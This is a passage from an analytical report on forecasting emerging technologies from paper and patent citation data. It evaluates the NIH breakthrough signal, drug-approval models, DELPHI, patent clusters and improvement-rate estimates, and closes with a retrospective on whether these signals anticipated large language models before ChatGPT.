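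CSET trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the remaining 20%. Dividing the clusters is better than dividing the examples at random, because the same cluster can appear once for each of the eight forecast years. A random division could put a cluster's growth from 2017 to 2020 in the training set and the almost identical example for 2018 to 2021 in the test set. Good results with CSET's division therefore show that the network can recognise growth in clusters it was not trained on, provided they come from the same years.

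These results do not show that the network can predict the future. The training and test clusters cover the same period, so the network trains on outcomes up to 2025 even when it is tested on forecasts from 2018. If topics with many preprints grew unusually fast in the early 2020s, for example, the network could learn this from the training clusters and apply it to the test clusters, although nobody could have known it in 2018. Columbia's test of technical terms had the same weakness. The current map is another source of leakage, because its clusters reflect citations and text from after most of the forecast dates.

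A test that divides the data by date would be stricter. A forecaster at the end of 2022 could have known the outcomes of forecasts made up to 2019, so CSET could train the network on the forecast years 2015 to 2019 and test it on 2022. CSET would also have to build the map from papers published by the end of 2022. The network would probably do worse than on the present test, but the result would better indicate how it will perform in use, where the old formula's results were disappointing.

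The network's current forecasts will provide such a test. The July 2026 update uses data up to the end of 2025 to predict growth in 2026, 2027 and 2028, which gives users about two and a half years of notice. CSET may redraw the map before 2029, so checking the forecasts then may require saved lists of the papers in each cluster as well as the saved warnings.

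## Predicting breakthroughs and new drugs in biomedicine

The FUSE and CSET forecasts predict that researchers will publish more on a topic, which is little evidence that they will achieve anything. In biomedicine, several teams have tried to predict the achievement itself, such as a prize-winning discovery or a new drug, and they report much better results. The most striking result comes from a team at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, which reported that 17 of its 18 warnings were followed by a breakthrough.

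### The NIH breakthrough signal

*Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) derives its signal from co-citation maps of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Willis, a former NIH official who co-wrote the study, explains the method for general readers in *Making Our Own Luck*. An algorithm sorts about 18 million papers into roughly 50,000 research clusters. The team chose 21 clusters whose discoveries had won a major award, such as a Nobel Prize or a Lasker Award for medical research, and looked for what they had in common beforehand.

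The team drew a separate map for each year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers published by that year, and matched the clusters from one year to the next. Clusters could therefore form, split and merge, whereas the Scopus maps behind the growth forecasts used a fixed set of clusters. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, reports that mergers were more common on the paths that led to breakthroughs.

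Each of the 21 clusters went through a burst of activity before its breakthrough. Many of their papers were new, many had moved in from other clusters, and many quickly became influential, which the team measured by comparing a paper's citations with the norm for its age and field. According to Townson, the share of new papers was the best single indicator. Willis suggests that a promising advance leads many scientists to change direction and stake their careers on it because they want to take part in a major discovery. Willis says the pattern appears five years before the discovery on average, and up to thirty years before the prize. Davis and colleagues put the longest warning before a breakthrough at twelve years.

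Only four or five clusters a year show the signal, or about one in 10,000, whereas CSET issued 2,000 growth warnings for about 56,000 clusters. The strict cut-off probably accounts for some of the difference in precision, because the highest-scoring predictions are usually the most reliable. Journal prestige was a much poorer predictor of breakthroughs. Townson reports that 135 clusters in the comparison group had a higher average journal citation rate than the breakthrough clusters.

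### Seventeen out of eighteen

For the test, the team listed every signal in the data for 1994 to 1997 and traced what became of each cluster. Willis reports 18 signals, 17 of which led to a breakthrough. The breakthroughs included the sequencing of the human genome and the directed evolution of enzymes, which won a Nobel Prize in 2018. Townson says the 18 signals cover two test periods, 1994 to 1997 and 2014 to 2017, but at four or five signals a year, 18 fits a single four-year period better.

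Seventeen out of 18 is a precision of 94%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to nearly 100%, but even 73% would be twice the precision of the Scopus growth forecasts. However, the outcome is much less clearly defined than in those forecasts, which are scored by a fixed rule after three years. Here the team itself judged whether a cluster had led to a breakthrough, with more than 25 years of hindsight and no deadline. A cluster can also split into several others, each with its own chance of success. Willis does not report how many equally busy clusters without a signal led to a breakthrough by the same standard, and the 94% can't be interpreted without that figure.

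One of the 17 successes is the development of quality-of-life questionnaires for people with HIV. The results helped patients and activists argue that relieving symptoms was worthwhile even without a cure. This may well have mattered a great deal to patients, but Willis and colleagues found no significant recognition for the questionnaires' developers. By Townson's count, 16 of the 18 clusters received a major award, which would reduce the precision to 89%.

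Nobody knows the method's recall. All 21 of the original breakthroughs showed the pattern, but the team derived the pattern from them, so those cases cannot be used to test it. Willis accepts that the method may miss breakthroughs, and says the small number of cases makes formal estimates of accuracy difficult. If M is the number of breakthroughs that gave no signal in the test period, the CSI is 17/(18 + M). Fifty misses would bring this down to 25%, the FUSE threshold. That many is unlikely if a breakthrough must have won a Nobel or a Lasker, since committees award just a few of these a year, but quite plausible if the definition is broad enough to include a set of questionnaires.

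The test handles leakage better than most. In replies to readers published by the Good Science Project, Willis says the team carefully removed later information from the historical data. But the 21 examples were chosen using later prizes. A forecaster in 1997 could have learned the pattern only from discoveries that had won a prize by then.

The team also applied the method to data for 2014 to 2017. One signal, in 2016, was for a technique that images blood vessels with light, and its developers won a Lasker Award in 2023. Davis and colleagues did not post their study until December 2025, so the forecast was not public before the award, although Willis presents it as a prediction that has started to come true.

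NIH now uses the method to scan more than 35 million publications and predict breakthroughs two to twelve years ahead. Its *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* illustrates the tool with four topics, including mRNA vaccines and cancer treatments that use a patient's own modified immune cells. These examples are impressive, but they are selected successes, so they don't show how often the tool is wrong.

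Willis proposes an experiment that would provide better evidence. A funder would randomly choose half of the roughly 30 signals from 2018 to 2023 and support them for a decade at about $300 million a year. After five and ten years, it would compare the number of breakthroughs in the two halves. This would mainly test whether the money helps, but the unfunded half would also show how often breakthroughs follow signals without extra support. That rate would be more informative if the funder also tracked some similar clusters without a signal.

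### The COX-2 painkillers

Willis acknowledges one false alarm, the development of Vioxx and Celebrex, painkillers from a class called COX-2 inhibitors. The research met all the criteria for a breakthrough, and in the early 2000s many people celebrated the drugs as effective and non-addictive. Five years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, researchers linked it to serious heart problems and its manufacturer withdrew it. Celebrex is still on sale with a warning.

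The signal correctly showed that scientists were excited about these drugs. It could not show that one of them was harmful, because the researchers publishing and citing the papers did not yet know. Willis points out that a funder who followed expert opinion would have made the same mistake. This is a fair defence of using the method to guide funding, but it also means the signal may add little to what specialists already think.

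The warning was correct as a forecast of FDA approval, but as a forecast of a lasting improvement in treatment it was a false alarm, at least for Vioxx.

### The leptin signal by date

Leptin is a hormone that regulates appetite and body fat. Around 1950, scientists noticed a strain of mice with an inherited form of obesity, and early experiments suggested that something in the blood controlled appetite. Researchers did not identify the substance until the 1990s. The table compares Willis's dates with the year of the signal.

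| Event | Year | Timing of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identify the gene | 1994 | 2 years late |
| Three prominent papers show that its product is a hormone that regulates body weight | 1995 | 1 year late |
| The signal appears in the data | 1996 | – |
| Friedman and Douglas Coleman win a Lasker Award | 2010 | 14 years early |

In practice, publication and indexing delays would have made the warning come a little later. The wait for journal publication still affects the method because its co-citation analysis does not yet include preprints. *Can we spot scientific breakthroughs before they happen?* (preLights, 2026) lists adding them as future work.

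The signal could not have helped anyone find leptin, because it came from the rush of papers after the discovery. Any specialist who read the three papers in 1995 would have known that something important had happened. The signal could still have helped someone who wanted to develop treatments or who did not follow obesity research, and it came long before the prize.

This example is hard to reconcile with an average warning of five years before the discovery. Other clusters may have given much earlier signals, or the team may sometimes date the breakthrough to an event after the first finding. Either way, the average is a poor guide to how much notice a user would get.

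### Forecasting drug approvals

FDA approval is a clearer outcome than a breakthrough, because it has a definite date and the researchers do not decide whether it happened. Arabi and Hutchins used a similar method in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026) to predict which research clusters would lead to an approved drug. They started with 99 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017 and found the papers that reported the main trials behind each approval. They then traced the clusters containing those papers back through yearly maps, each drawn only from data available at the time.

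Arabi and Hutchins's model estimates a cluster's chance of leading to an approval from 13 features. The estimate rises when a large share of the cluster's papers are recent, when its papers are highly cited, and when they focus on clinical research. It also rises when the cluster has a large share of reviews and news articles, which suggests that the model often picks out topics that specialists have already noticed. The model worked better when Arabi and Hutchins removed some redundant citations from the map. They removed the link from paper A to paper B if another paper in A's reference list also cited B.

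They report an F1 score of 0.84. F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Like CSI, F1 leaves out correctly ignored topics, and the two are related by CSI = F1/(2 − F1). An F1 of 0.84 is therefore equivalent to a CSI of 72%, nearly three times the FUSE threshold.

But this figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of clusters that did and did not lead to an approval, and in practice very few do. Suppose, for illustration, that precision and recall on the balanced sample are both 84%, so the model also flags 16% of the clusters that do not lead to an approval. Among 10,000 clusters, 100 of which will lead to an approval, it would give 84 correct warnings and 1,584 false alarms. Recall would still be 84%, but precision would fall to 5% and F1 to below 0.1. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but also lower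 recall. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct, because Arabi and Hutchins had data for only a minority of approved drugs.

An earlier model from the NIH group, described in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019), was tested on an unbalanced sample. It used data from the first two years after a paper's publication to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite the paper. The model was right 84% of the time, but its F1 was 0.56, or a CSI of 39%. The two models had different tasks, so the gap between their F1 scores does not measure the effect of balancing alone.

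Using a stricter cut-off, Arabi and Hutchins found a signal before approval for 81 of the 99 drugs. For about 65%, the signal came at least eight years before approval, and the most common lead time was ten years. For 29 drugs, they could also compare the signal with the start of a phase 2 trial, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients. The signal came first for 86% of them.

However, Arabi and Hutchins used the 99 drugs to develop the model. As a separate check, they tested it on ten best-selling drugs outside that sample. Eight had a signal before approval, and six had one at least seven years before. This suggests that the model works for other successful drugs, though the check measured only recall, and on a very small sample.

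Arabi and Hutchins also examined 21 drugs that looked promising in phase 2 trials but failed in larger phase 3 trials. Thirteen of them (62%) had a signal, compared with 82% of the approved drugs. Arabi and Hutchins report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.55), but Fisher's exact test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is weak evidence that the model separates successes from failures. For the 13 failed drugs with a signal, it appeared on average seven years before the failure became known.

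Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the model identifies promising lines of research rather than individual drugs. The cancer drug iniparib failed, for example, but other drugs in the same class succeeded. The most frequent subject terms in a cluster usually included the disease that the approved drug would treat, but seldom the drug itself. The drug clusters scored 0.31 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than clusters of similar size on the same disease in the same year, so the model does more than pick out heavily researched diseases.

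They have also published 43 forecasts based on data up to 2025. The list includes only the highest-scoring cluster for each main subject term, so there may have been many more high-scoring clusters. Some of the topics are broad, such as an imbalance in the body's microbes or the spread of infections between patients. An approval somewhere in so broad a field would be weak evidence of the model's accuracy, so a good test would need to specify in advance which approvals count.

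### DELPHI and high-impact papers

Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, made predictions for individual papers instead of clusters. Their system, DELPHI, uses a network of papers, authors and institutions from 42 journals, many of them highly prestigious. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021), DELPHI analysed almost 1.7 million papers using 29 features, including citations, authorship and journal.

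Ham explains in *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* that DELPHI is meant to identify papers that will rank in the top 5% for influence five years after publication. It measures influence by a paper's position in the citation network, giving more weight to citations from influential papers and adjusting for the paper's age.

In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 biotechnologies that experts considered seminal, a recall of 95% on a short list of famous successes. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* wrongly interprets this as meaning that DELPHI classifies 95% of papers correctly.

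Times Higher Education reports that selecting papers by their citation counts after two years produced about 40% false positives, and that DELPHI halved that figure. Ham reports that DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of those that a citation threshold would have missed.

Jiang, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of medical technologies may be predicted using constructed graph bibliometrics*, report that DELPHI's balanced accuracy was 0.77 with one year of data after publication and 0.87 with two. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. When only 5% of papers are positive, a balanced accuracy of 0.87 can mean very different levels of precision. Precision is 26% if recall and the share of negatives classified correctly are both 87%, but 80% if they are 75% and 99% respectively.

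Jiang and colleagues applied the same approach to about 1.5 million papers from 40 medical journals and obtained a balanced accuracy above 0.95, even without data from after publication. This figure is probably inflated. To balance the sample, they created artificial high-impact papers by interpolating between real ones before dividing the data into training and test sets. The test set could therefore contain artificial papers derived from the training papers. They also acknowledge that the measure of influence they predict is one of the model's inputs, though they argue that its current value does not determine its future value. They call for tests on future papers.

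Daniel Koch of King's College London, quoted by Horizons, said that defining impact by citations, as DELPHI does, rewards science for referring to itself. Other critics quoted there feared that the system would perpetuate existing biases about gender and background, or that a measure used to award funding would stop being a good measure once researchers aimed for it. Weis told Ham that users must guard against models that rely on an author's reputation or institution. In response to a similar concern about researchers gaming the NIH signal, Willis has said that its mathematics makes it hard for them to trigger it for their own work.

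Influence on other researchers, like growth, does not measure danger. Some of the papers DELPHI picked were also already prominent. Weis and Jacobson listed around 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to have a high impact by 2023. One, on combining data about gene activity in single cells, had 1,040 citations by 2019. Another, on a new way to make DNA, had only 49, so it is a better example of an early forecast.

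### Why biomedicine is a favourable case

Biomedical researchers publish a great deal, and PubMed indexes their papers with standard subject terms. Companies also leave a public record of work they hope to sell. They need to convince the FDA that a drug is safe and effective, and since 2007 US law has required them to register trial data publicly. Patents let them publish without giving up the right to profit from the drug. The record has gaps, and many companies deposit trial results late, but Arabi and Hutchins did not need those results because the earlier papers were available.

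Drugs also take a long time to develop. Arabi and Hutchins cite an estimate of 17 years from the basic research behind a drug to its use in medical practice, so much of the lead time in their forecasts comes from the trials that must follow the signal. In a field where a discovery could be in use within two years, a signal that took as long to appear as leptin's would come too late to give any warning.

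Researchers can use drug approvals and prizes as dated outcomes to train and test a model. Approvals are more useful because they have a clear legal definition. Prizes can come decades after the research, so it is too early to say how well the NIH method has done on recent work.

A forecast about another technology would still need the early research to be public. Enough researchers would also have to join the topic to produce a visible burst of papers, because these methods cannot detect an advance by a small group that nobody follows. The remaining work must take longer than publishing the papers, indexing them and mapping the field. To check the forecasts, someone must define the event in advance and be able to date it, though this does not require a prize or a regulator. There must also be enough past events to learn from, and there may not be for a technology whose dangerous uses are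 new or rare. Even the 21 breakthroughs behind the NIH signal are too few for a reliable estimate of its accuracy.

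## Patent clusters and rates of technical improvement

Most technologies have no regulator whose approvals could be used to test forecasts, but researchers have tried to predict other outcomes from patent citations. These include whether a patent office will create a new class for a technology, which patents inventors will cite far more often than others, and how fast machines will improve. Engineers' records of improvement are better evidence of a capability than any count of documents.

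### A new patent class

In *Prediction of emerging technologies based on analysis of the US patent citation*, Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012) start from the idea that new technologies often combine older ones from different fields. They give each US patent a citation vector, which records how often patents in each of 36 fields cite it. A citation counts for less if it comes from a patent that cites many others. They set the entry for the patent's own field to zero, because they are interested in its influence on other fields, and scale the vector so that only the proportions matter.

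For example, a coating patent might have a weighted citation count of 3 from optics and 4 from semiconductor devices. These counts form a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by that length gives 0.6 for optics, 0.8 for semiconductors and zero for everything else. A patent with counts of 6 and 8 gets the same scaled vector, although inventors cite it twice as often. An algorithm then groups patents with similar vectors. If a group separates from its neighbours over the years, it may be a new technology.

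Érdi and colleagues tested a citation-based clustering algorithm on patents in agriculture, food and textiles. In 1997 the US patent office created class 442, for fabrics, and moved older patents into it. Using citations up to January 1991, six years before the class existed, the algorithm divided the patents into seven clusters. One cluster contained most of the patents that the office later moved to class 442, and almost no others. The correlation between membership in this cluster and in the later class was 0.91.

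This is a single example, which the researchers chose partly because it contained a new class to find. They did not count how many other clusters looked new but never became a class, so the method's precision is unknown. By January 1991 the patent office had already granted 2,815 of the patents it would later move to class 442, 15% of all the patents in the test. The method therefore detected an established group of patents that did not yet have its own class, which is easier than detecting a technology at its start. Some later information may also have leaked into the test, because the 36 fields come from a scheme published in 2001, when class 442 already existed.

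The newest patents are the hardest to analyze with this method. Of the 18,833 patents in the 1991 data, 59% had no citations from other fields and dropped out of the analysis. Recent patents are especially likely to drop out because they have had little time to be cited. A technology that has just appeared would also be in a small cluster, and Érdi and colleagues found that large clusters were stable but small ones might not be. They therefore recommend that experts check any small cluster that looks promising.

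### The Emerging Clusters Model

Analysts can also judge a new patent as soon as it comes out by looking at the older patents it cites. In *The Emerging Clusters Project Final Report*, Breitzman and Thomas (2007) describe an early version of this method that they developed for the US Department of Commerce.

They begin with "hot" patents, which have at least ten citations from patents issued in the last 20 months. These recent citations must also make up a large enough share of the total. For 2006, the rule was

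recent citations ÷ all citations > (year of issue − 1958) ÷ 84

To qualify, a patent from 1998 needed more than 48% of its citations to be recent, while one from 1977 needed only 23% because it had had much longer to collect citations. A 1998 University of Minnesota patent on a cheap way to print very fine patterns on computer chips qualified easily, with 94 recent citations out of 127.

The rule can also pick out an old patent when inventors suddenly find a use for it. Upjohn, a drug company, patented minoxidil in 1969 and developed it to treat high blood pressure. Most of the patent's citations came in the 1980s and 1990s, when inventors were using the drug to treat hair loss.

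An algorithm then groups hot patents that share many of the same citing patents. The recent patents that cite a group form a next-generation cluster, and these clusters are the candidates for emerging technologies. Breitzman and Thomas score each cluster using information available when its patents come out. The score rises if universities or government agencies own some of the patents, if the patents cite many scientific papers, and if they cite many earlier patents from varied fields.

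They tried more than 100,000 random combinations of weights to find one that gave high scores to clusters with patents from the Advanced Technology Program, a US government programme that funded industrial research too risky for private investors. The score therefore favours technologies that resemble publicly funded research. A technology that a few companies developed with little reference to scientific papers would tend to score low, even if it was important.

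The first test measured how many of the programme's patents the method had selected before any scoring. Of the 107 issued between January 2001 and August 2002, the method had selected 53 as next-generation patents, a recall of 50%. But the next-generation patents made up 27% of all US patents from that period, so a random selection of the same size would have included about 29 of the 107.

Breitzman and Thomas also checked how often later patents cited the ones in their clusters. The table shows these citation counts relative to the average for patents of the same age and class.

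| Patents issued | Top-scoring 10% of clusters | Lowest-scoring 10% |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 to August 1998 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| January 2001 to August 2002 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

The earlier period is the better test because the weights were set using data from the later one. An average patent receives about three citations in its first five years, so a 49% advantage amounts to one or two extra citations per patent. The lowest-scoring clusters had almost no advantage, although their patents also cited hot patents, so most of the advantage seems to come from selecting clusters by score.

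*The Emerging Clusters Model* (Breitzman and Thomas, 2015) extended the method to several patent systems and tested it on a large scale for the first time. Patents in the clusters again had a significantly higher impact on later technology than patents outside them. The model defines the clusters as soon as each period ends, without later information, so the test is reasonably well protected from leakage.

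*Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers* (Han and Magee, 2017) reports that the model identified 6,593 emerging clusters for 2007 to 2010, averaging about eight patents each. That is more than 30 clusters a week, so an analyst would probably have time to study only the highest-scoring ones.

### What later citations show

There is good evidence that a patent's citations are related to its importance. Breitzman and Thomas refer to studies in which patents on award-winning inventions had twice as many citations as typical patents, and in which companies with highly cited patents had higher sales and profits. These results are averages, and Breitzman and Thomas point out that some important patents receive few citations.

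A citation also does not always mean that one inventor learned from another. Érdi and colleagues note that attorneys and patent examiners often add citations after searching for similar inventions. Such a citation shows that the two inventions are related, but the later inventor may not have known of the earlier one. Even if inventors supplied every citation, a high count would not show that the invention works reliably, that anyone has built it or that it could cause harm.

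Part of the citation advantage may reflect how active a speciality is. Breitzman and Thomas compare patents with others in the same class, but a class can include both active and quiet specialities. A patent in an active speciality will probably receive more citations than the class average, even if the invention is ordinary.

Patents do not usually give earlier warning than papers. Han and Magee compared the emerging patent clusters with 71 emerging research topics that another team had found in papers from the same years. The links between them were statistically significant but weak, and the patent clusters did not usually come first. *Emerging technologies* (2010), a review of quantitative methods, also concludes that patents lag publications.

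Patents could still show which research is moving towards practical use, though research seldom leads directly to a technology. Han and Magee studied 605,212 patents in 44 technologies and knew of only one clear case where a new scientific discovery had led almost directly to a technology, a sensor for magnetic data storage. On average, the patents in each technology cited papers from 36 scientific categories in 2010. A growing research topic may therefore contribute to many technologies, and it would be hard to predict which. The Emerging Technology Observatory now also groups patents into clusters and plans a Map of Patents, which should make these connections easier to examine.

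### Estimating rates of improvement

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses patents to estimate how fast a technology's performance improves. The growth forecasts do not measure this, because a topic can grow without any technical advance.

The group needed technologies whose progress engineers had already measured. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides such data for technologies from electric motors to genome sequencing. For each technology, Triulzi and Magee plot record performances on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope is the improvement rate k, and performance multiplies by e^k each year. At a rate of 0.33, for example, performance grows 39% a year and doubles about every two years. The lines fit well, so most of these technologies improved at a fairly steady rate for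 decades.

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) looked for a patent measure that could predict how fast a technology improves. The best predictor was the centrality of the patents that the technology's own patents cite. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it. If a patent builds directly or indirectly on 50 earlier patents, and 20 later ones build on it, it connects roughly 50 × 20 = 1,000 pairs of earlier and later patents.

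Older patents have had more time to form such chains, and patents in some fields cite more than patents in others. The group therefore compares each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network, then ranks the patent against others from the same year. On this scale from 0 to 1, the patents cited by electronic computation patents average 0.78, while those cited by milling machine patents average 0.27.

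To choose between measures, the group fitted an equation to a random half of the technologies and used it to predict the improvement rates of the other half. They repeated this many times for every year up to 2015, using only patents granted by that year. This tests whether the equation works for technologies it was not fitted to, but it is a weaker test of whether it can forecast, because many of the improvements had already happened by the dates of the patents.

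Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates, which is a strong result for a single measure, but the remaining errors are large. The table gives examples from Triulzi and Magee's data, with the ratios in the last column calculated from their figures.

| Technology | Measure of performance | Observed rate | Estimated rate | Estimated ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computation | computations per second | 0.330 | 1.020 | 3.1 |
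| Integrated circuit processors | transistors per chip | 0.363 | 0.436 | 1.2 |
| Optical telecommunications | data rate × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 0.124 | 0.4 |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 0.121 | 1.7 |
| Milling machines | power relative to accuracy | 0.034 | 0.042 | 1.2 |

For 21 of the 30 technologies, the estimate is within a factor of two of the observed rate. If errors for other technologies are similar, about 95% of true rates should lie between a quarter of the estimate and three times it. The real range may be wider, because the group fitted the final equation to all 30.

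The equation separates fast-improving technologies from slow ones but ranks the fast ones less accurately. Optical telecommunications improved faster than any other technology in the data, yet six others have higher estimates. Electronic computation has the highest estimate by far, although eight others improved faster.

These errors can make a warning years too early or too late. If a technology will become dangerous once its performance is ten times what it is now, the time left is ln(10)/k years. For electronic computation, the estimated rate gives 2.3 years and the observed rate gives 7. For genome sequencing, the estimated rate gives 18.6 years and the observed rate gives 7.9, so relying on the estimate would put the danger almost 11 years too late.

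A steady rate of improvement can also change. The genome sequencing data end in 2004, a few years before new kinds of sequencing machines made costs fall much faster. An estimate for a whole technology describes its usual pace, so it is little help in predicting a sudden advance.

### The estimates for computing

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) applied the method to nearly the whole US patent system, which they divided into 1,757 technologies. According to MIT News, they found the patents for each technology by looking for overlaps between the US and international classification systems. The two systems sort inventions differently, so a patent that falls into the relevant class in both is more likely to belong to the technology. Han and Magee report that in earlier work with this approach, 80% to 90% of the selected patents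 were usually relevant.

Some of the highest estimates are for computing and software, at up to 228.8% a year. At that exponential rate, performance would grow almost tenfold every year. The estimate is three and a half times the fastest rate measured among the 30 original technologies used to fit the equation, which was 65%. Electronic computation, the only one of the 30 with an estimate above 60%, improved at a third of its estimated rate. Software probably does improve quickly, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

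The estimates are even less informative about current AI because they use patents granted up to June 2015, two years before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Newer patents would solve this problem, but the analyst would still have to decide what counts as performance.

Energy per kilogram is an obvious measure of progress in batteries, but AI has no equivalent because AI systems do many different things, and progress on one does not imply equal progress on another. Many tests also report the percentage of tasks completed, which cannot grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100%. The cost of reaching a fixed score avoids that limit, but it measures how quickly an existing capability becomes cheaper. For a dangerous capability, it is at least as important to know when a system can first do the task, and a steady improvement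 rate cannot predict this unless we know what level of performance the task requires.

### The timing of a patent signal

Patents also take a long time to become usable as evidence. The table follows an invention that a company applies to patent in January 2025, assuming that the patent office publishes the application after the usual 18 months and takes two years to grant the patent.

| Step | Date | Time since filing |
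|---|---|---|
| The company files the application | January 2025 | – |
| The office publishes it | July 2026 | 1 year 6 months |
| The office grants the patent | January 2027 | 2 years |
| New citations are most frequent | April 2028 | 3 years 3 months |

The date for citations is based on a finding by Érdi and colleagues that the chance of a new citation peaks about 15 months after a patent is granted.

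The Emerging Clusters Model could use the patent sooner. If the patent cites hot patents, it can join a cluster as soon as the office grants it in January 2027. The model is slower to detect a new line of work, because the invention that starts one may have no hot patents to cite. The model would then detect that invention only once its patent was hot itself, after at least ten later patents had cited it, probably in 2028 or later.

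AI companies can release several models in that time. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, less than four months apart. If a company had filed the application in January 2025 and used the invention in a model released that August, the application would have become public 11 months after the model, and citations would peak 21 months after that. Anyone with access to the model could have tested its capabilities long before the patent record showed anything unusual.

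The same delays would matter much less for a drug. If approval came 12 years after filing, in January 2037, an analyst who waited for the peak in citations would still have almost nine years' notice.

Papers are usually a better source than patents for AI because a company can post a paper within days of filing a patent application, almost 18 months before the patent office publishes the application. A patent would give earlier notice only if the company filed without publishing a paper, and even then a government can order some sensitive applications to stay secret.

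Patents are more likely to provide useful early warning of physical technologies, such as new chip-making equipment or laboratory machines. These often take years to get from patent application to reliable production, which leaves time for the application to become public and for other inventors to cite it.

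## What the signals said about AI before ChatGPT

Large language models are a good test of these methods, because the outcome is now clear and most of the early research was public. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a text. In about five years, the technology went from a way of translating sentences to ChatGPT, a program that anyone with an internet connection could use to answer questions and write essays or working code. Today's concerns about AI hacking networks or helping with biological weapons are mostly about language models and systems that use them, so an analyst who wanted early warning of those dangers would first have needed to notice the technology.

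### From the transformer to ChatGPT

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer as a neural network design for machine translation. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once, and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word affects the meaning of the others. It translated better than earlier networks and took much less time to train. The shorter training time turned out to matter more, because it let companies train much larger networks on much more text.

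The table shows the main steps that followed. Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Google files its first patent application for the transformer |
| June 2017 | Google researchers post the transformer paper |
| October 2018 | Google researchers post BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and that users can adapt to many language tasks |
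| November 2018 | The transformer patent application becomes public |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and writes fairly coherent paragraphs |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers post scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

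The patent gave no earlier warning than the paper. The Canadian record, Polosukhin and Vaswani (2018), shows that Google filed provisional US applications on 23 May and 4 August 2017 and a full application on 23 May 2018. The application became public on 29 November 2018, 18 months after the first filing. By then the paper had been available for about 17 months, and BERT was already out. The US patent office granted one of the US patents, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, in July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The Canadian office granted its version in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT.

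An analyst who read the application on the day it was published would still have had to guess what it might lead to. The abstract of the European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023), a later publication from the same family, describes a system that generates an output sequence from an input sequence. This description covers conversation and computer code as well as translation, but it also fits many older networks that never led to anything like ChatGPT.

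### The forecasts for 2014, 2018 and 2020

Three lists of fast-growing research clusters cover the years before ChatGPT. The first comes from the 2014 backtest by Klavans and colleagues, in which eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters grew as forecast. None of the ten was about language models. Most were about networks and mobile devices, including work on direct communication between phones and on moving a phone's computations to a remote computer. Only two had much to do with AI. One, on detecting events from Twitter posts, grew by 9.3% a year, and the other, on optimisation algorithms that imitate nature, grew by 17.9%.

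A fairer test of the 2014 list than a design first published in 2017 is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and had been advancing quickly in image recognition since 2012. Deep learning is not in the top ten, but the method produced 258 warnings for computing that year, so a deep learning cluster may well have been further down the list.

The 2018 list was a real forecast, with growth up to 2021 still to come. Its ten clusters are from the discipline that covers computer vision and language:

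- generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones;
- fault diagnosis in machinery;
- convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time;
- semantic image segmentation, which labels each part of a picture;
- deep computational models;
- image captioning;
- hate speech detection;
- ReLU networks, which are named after a simple function inside them;
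- few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples;
- word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar lists.

Word embedding is the closest to language models, since the language model BERT also turns words into lists of numbers, though it adjusts them to the surrounding text. Few-shot learning looks even better in hindsight, because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper is titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. But the cluster had only 53 papers, and in 2018 the term mostly referred to training image classifiers on a few labelled pictures. Companies were the top publishers in four of the ten clusters, with Google's parent company Alphabet leading three and Microsoft one.

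Rahkovsky and colleagues made the third forecast, which covered growth between May 2020 and May 2023. They predicted extreme growth for 161 of the 600 clusters in which most papers were about AI. The five highest-ranked language clusters were natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), text completion, neural conversation models, cross-lingual word embeddings and hate speech detection. This list is much closer to what happened. GPT-3 completes text, and ChatGPT is a neural conversation model. The natural language inference cluster probably also contained many papers on BERT, because researchers often tested BERT on that task.

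How well these lists did depends on how strictly one judges them. In the table, "partly" means that only a generous judge would accept the match.

| Forecast year | Closest topics | Field | Method | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Detecting events on Twitter | Partly | No | No |
| 2018 | Word embedding, few-shot learning | Yes | Partly | No |
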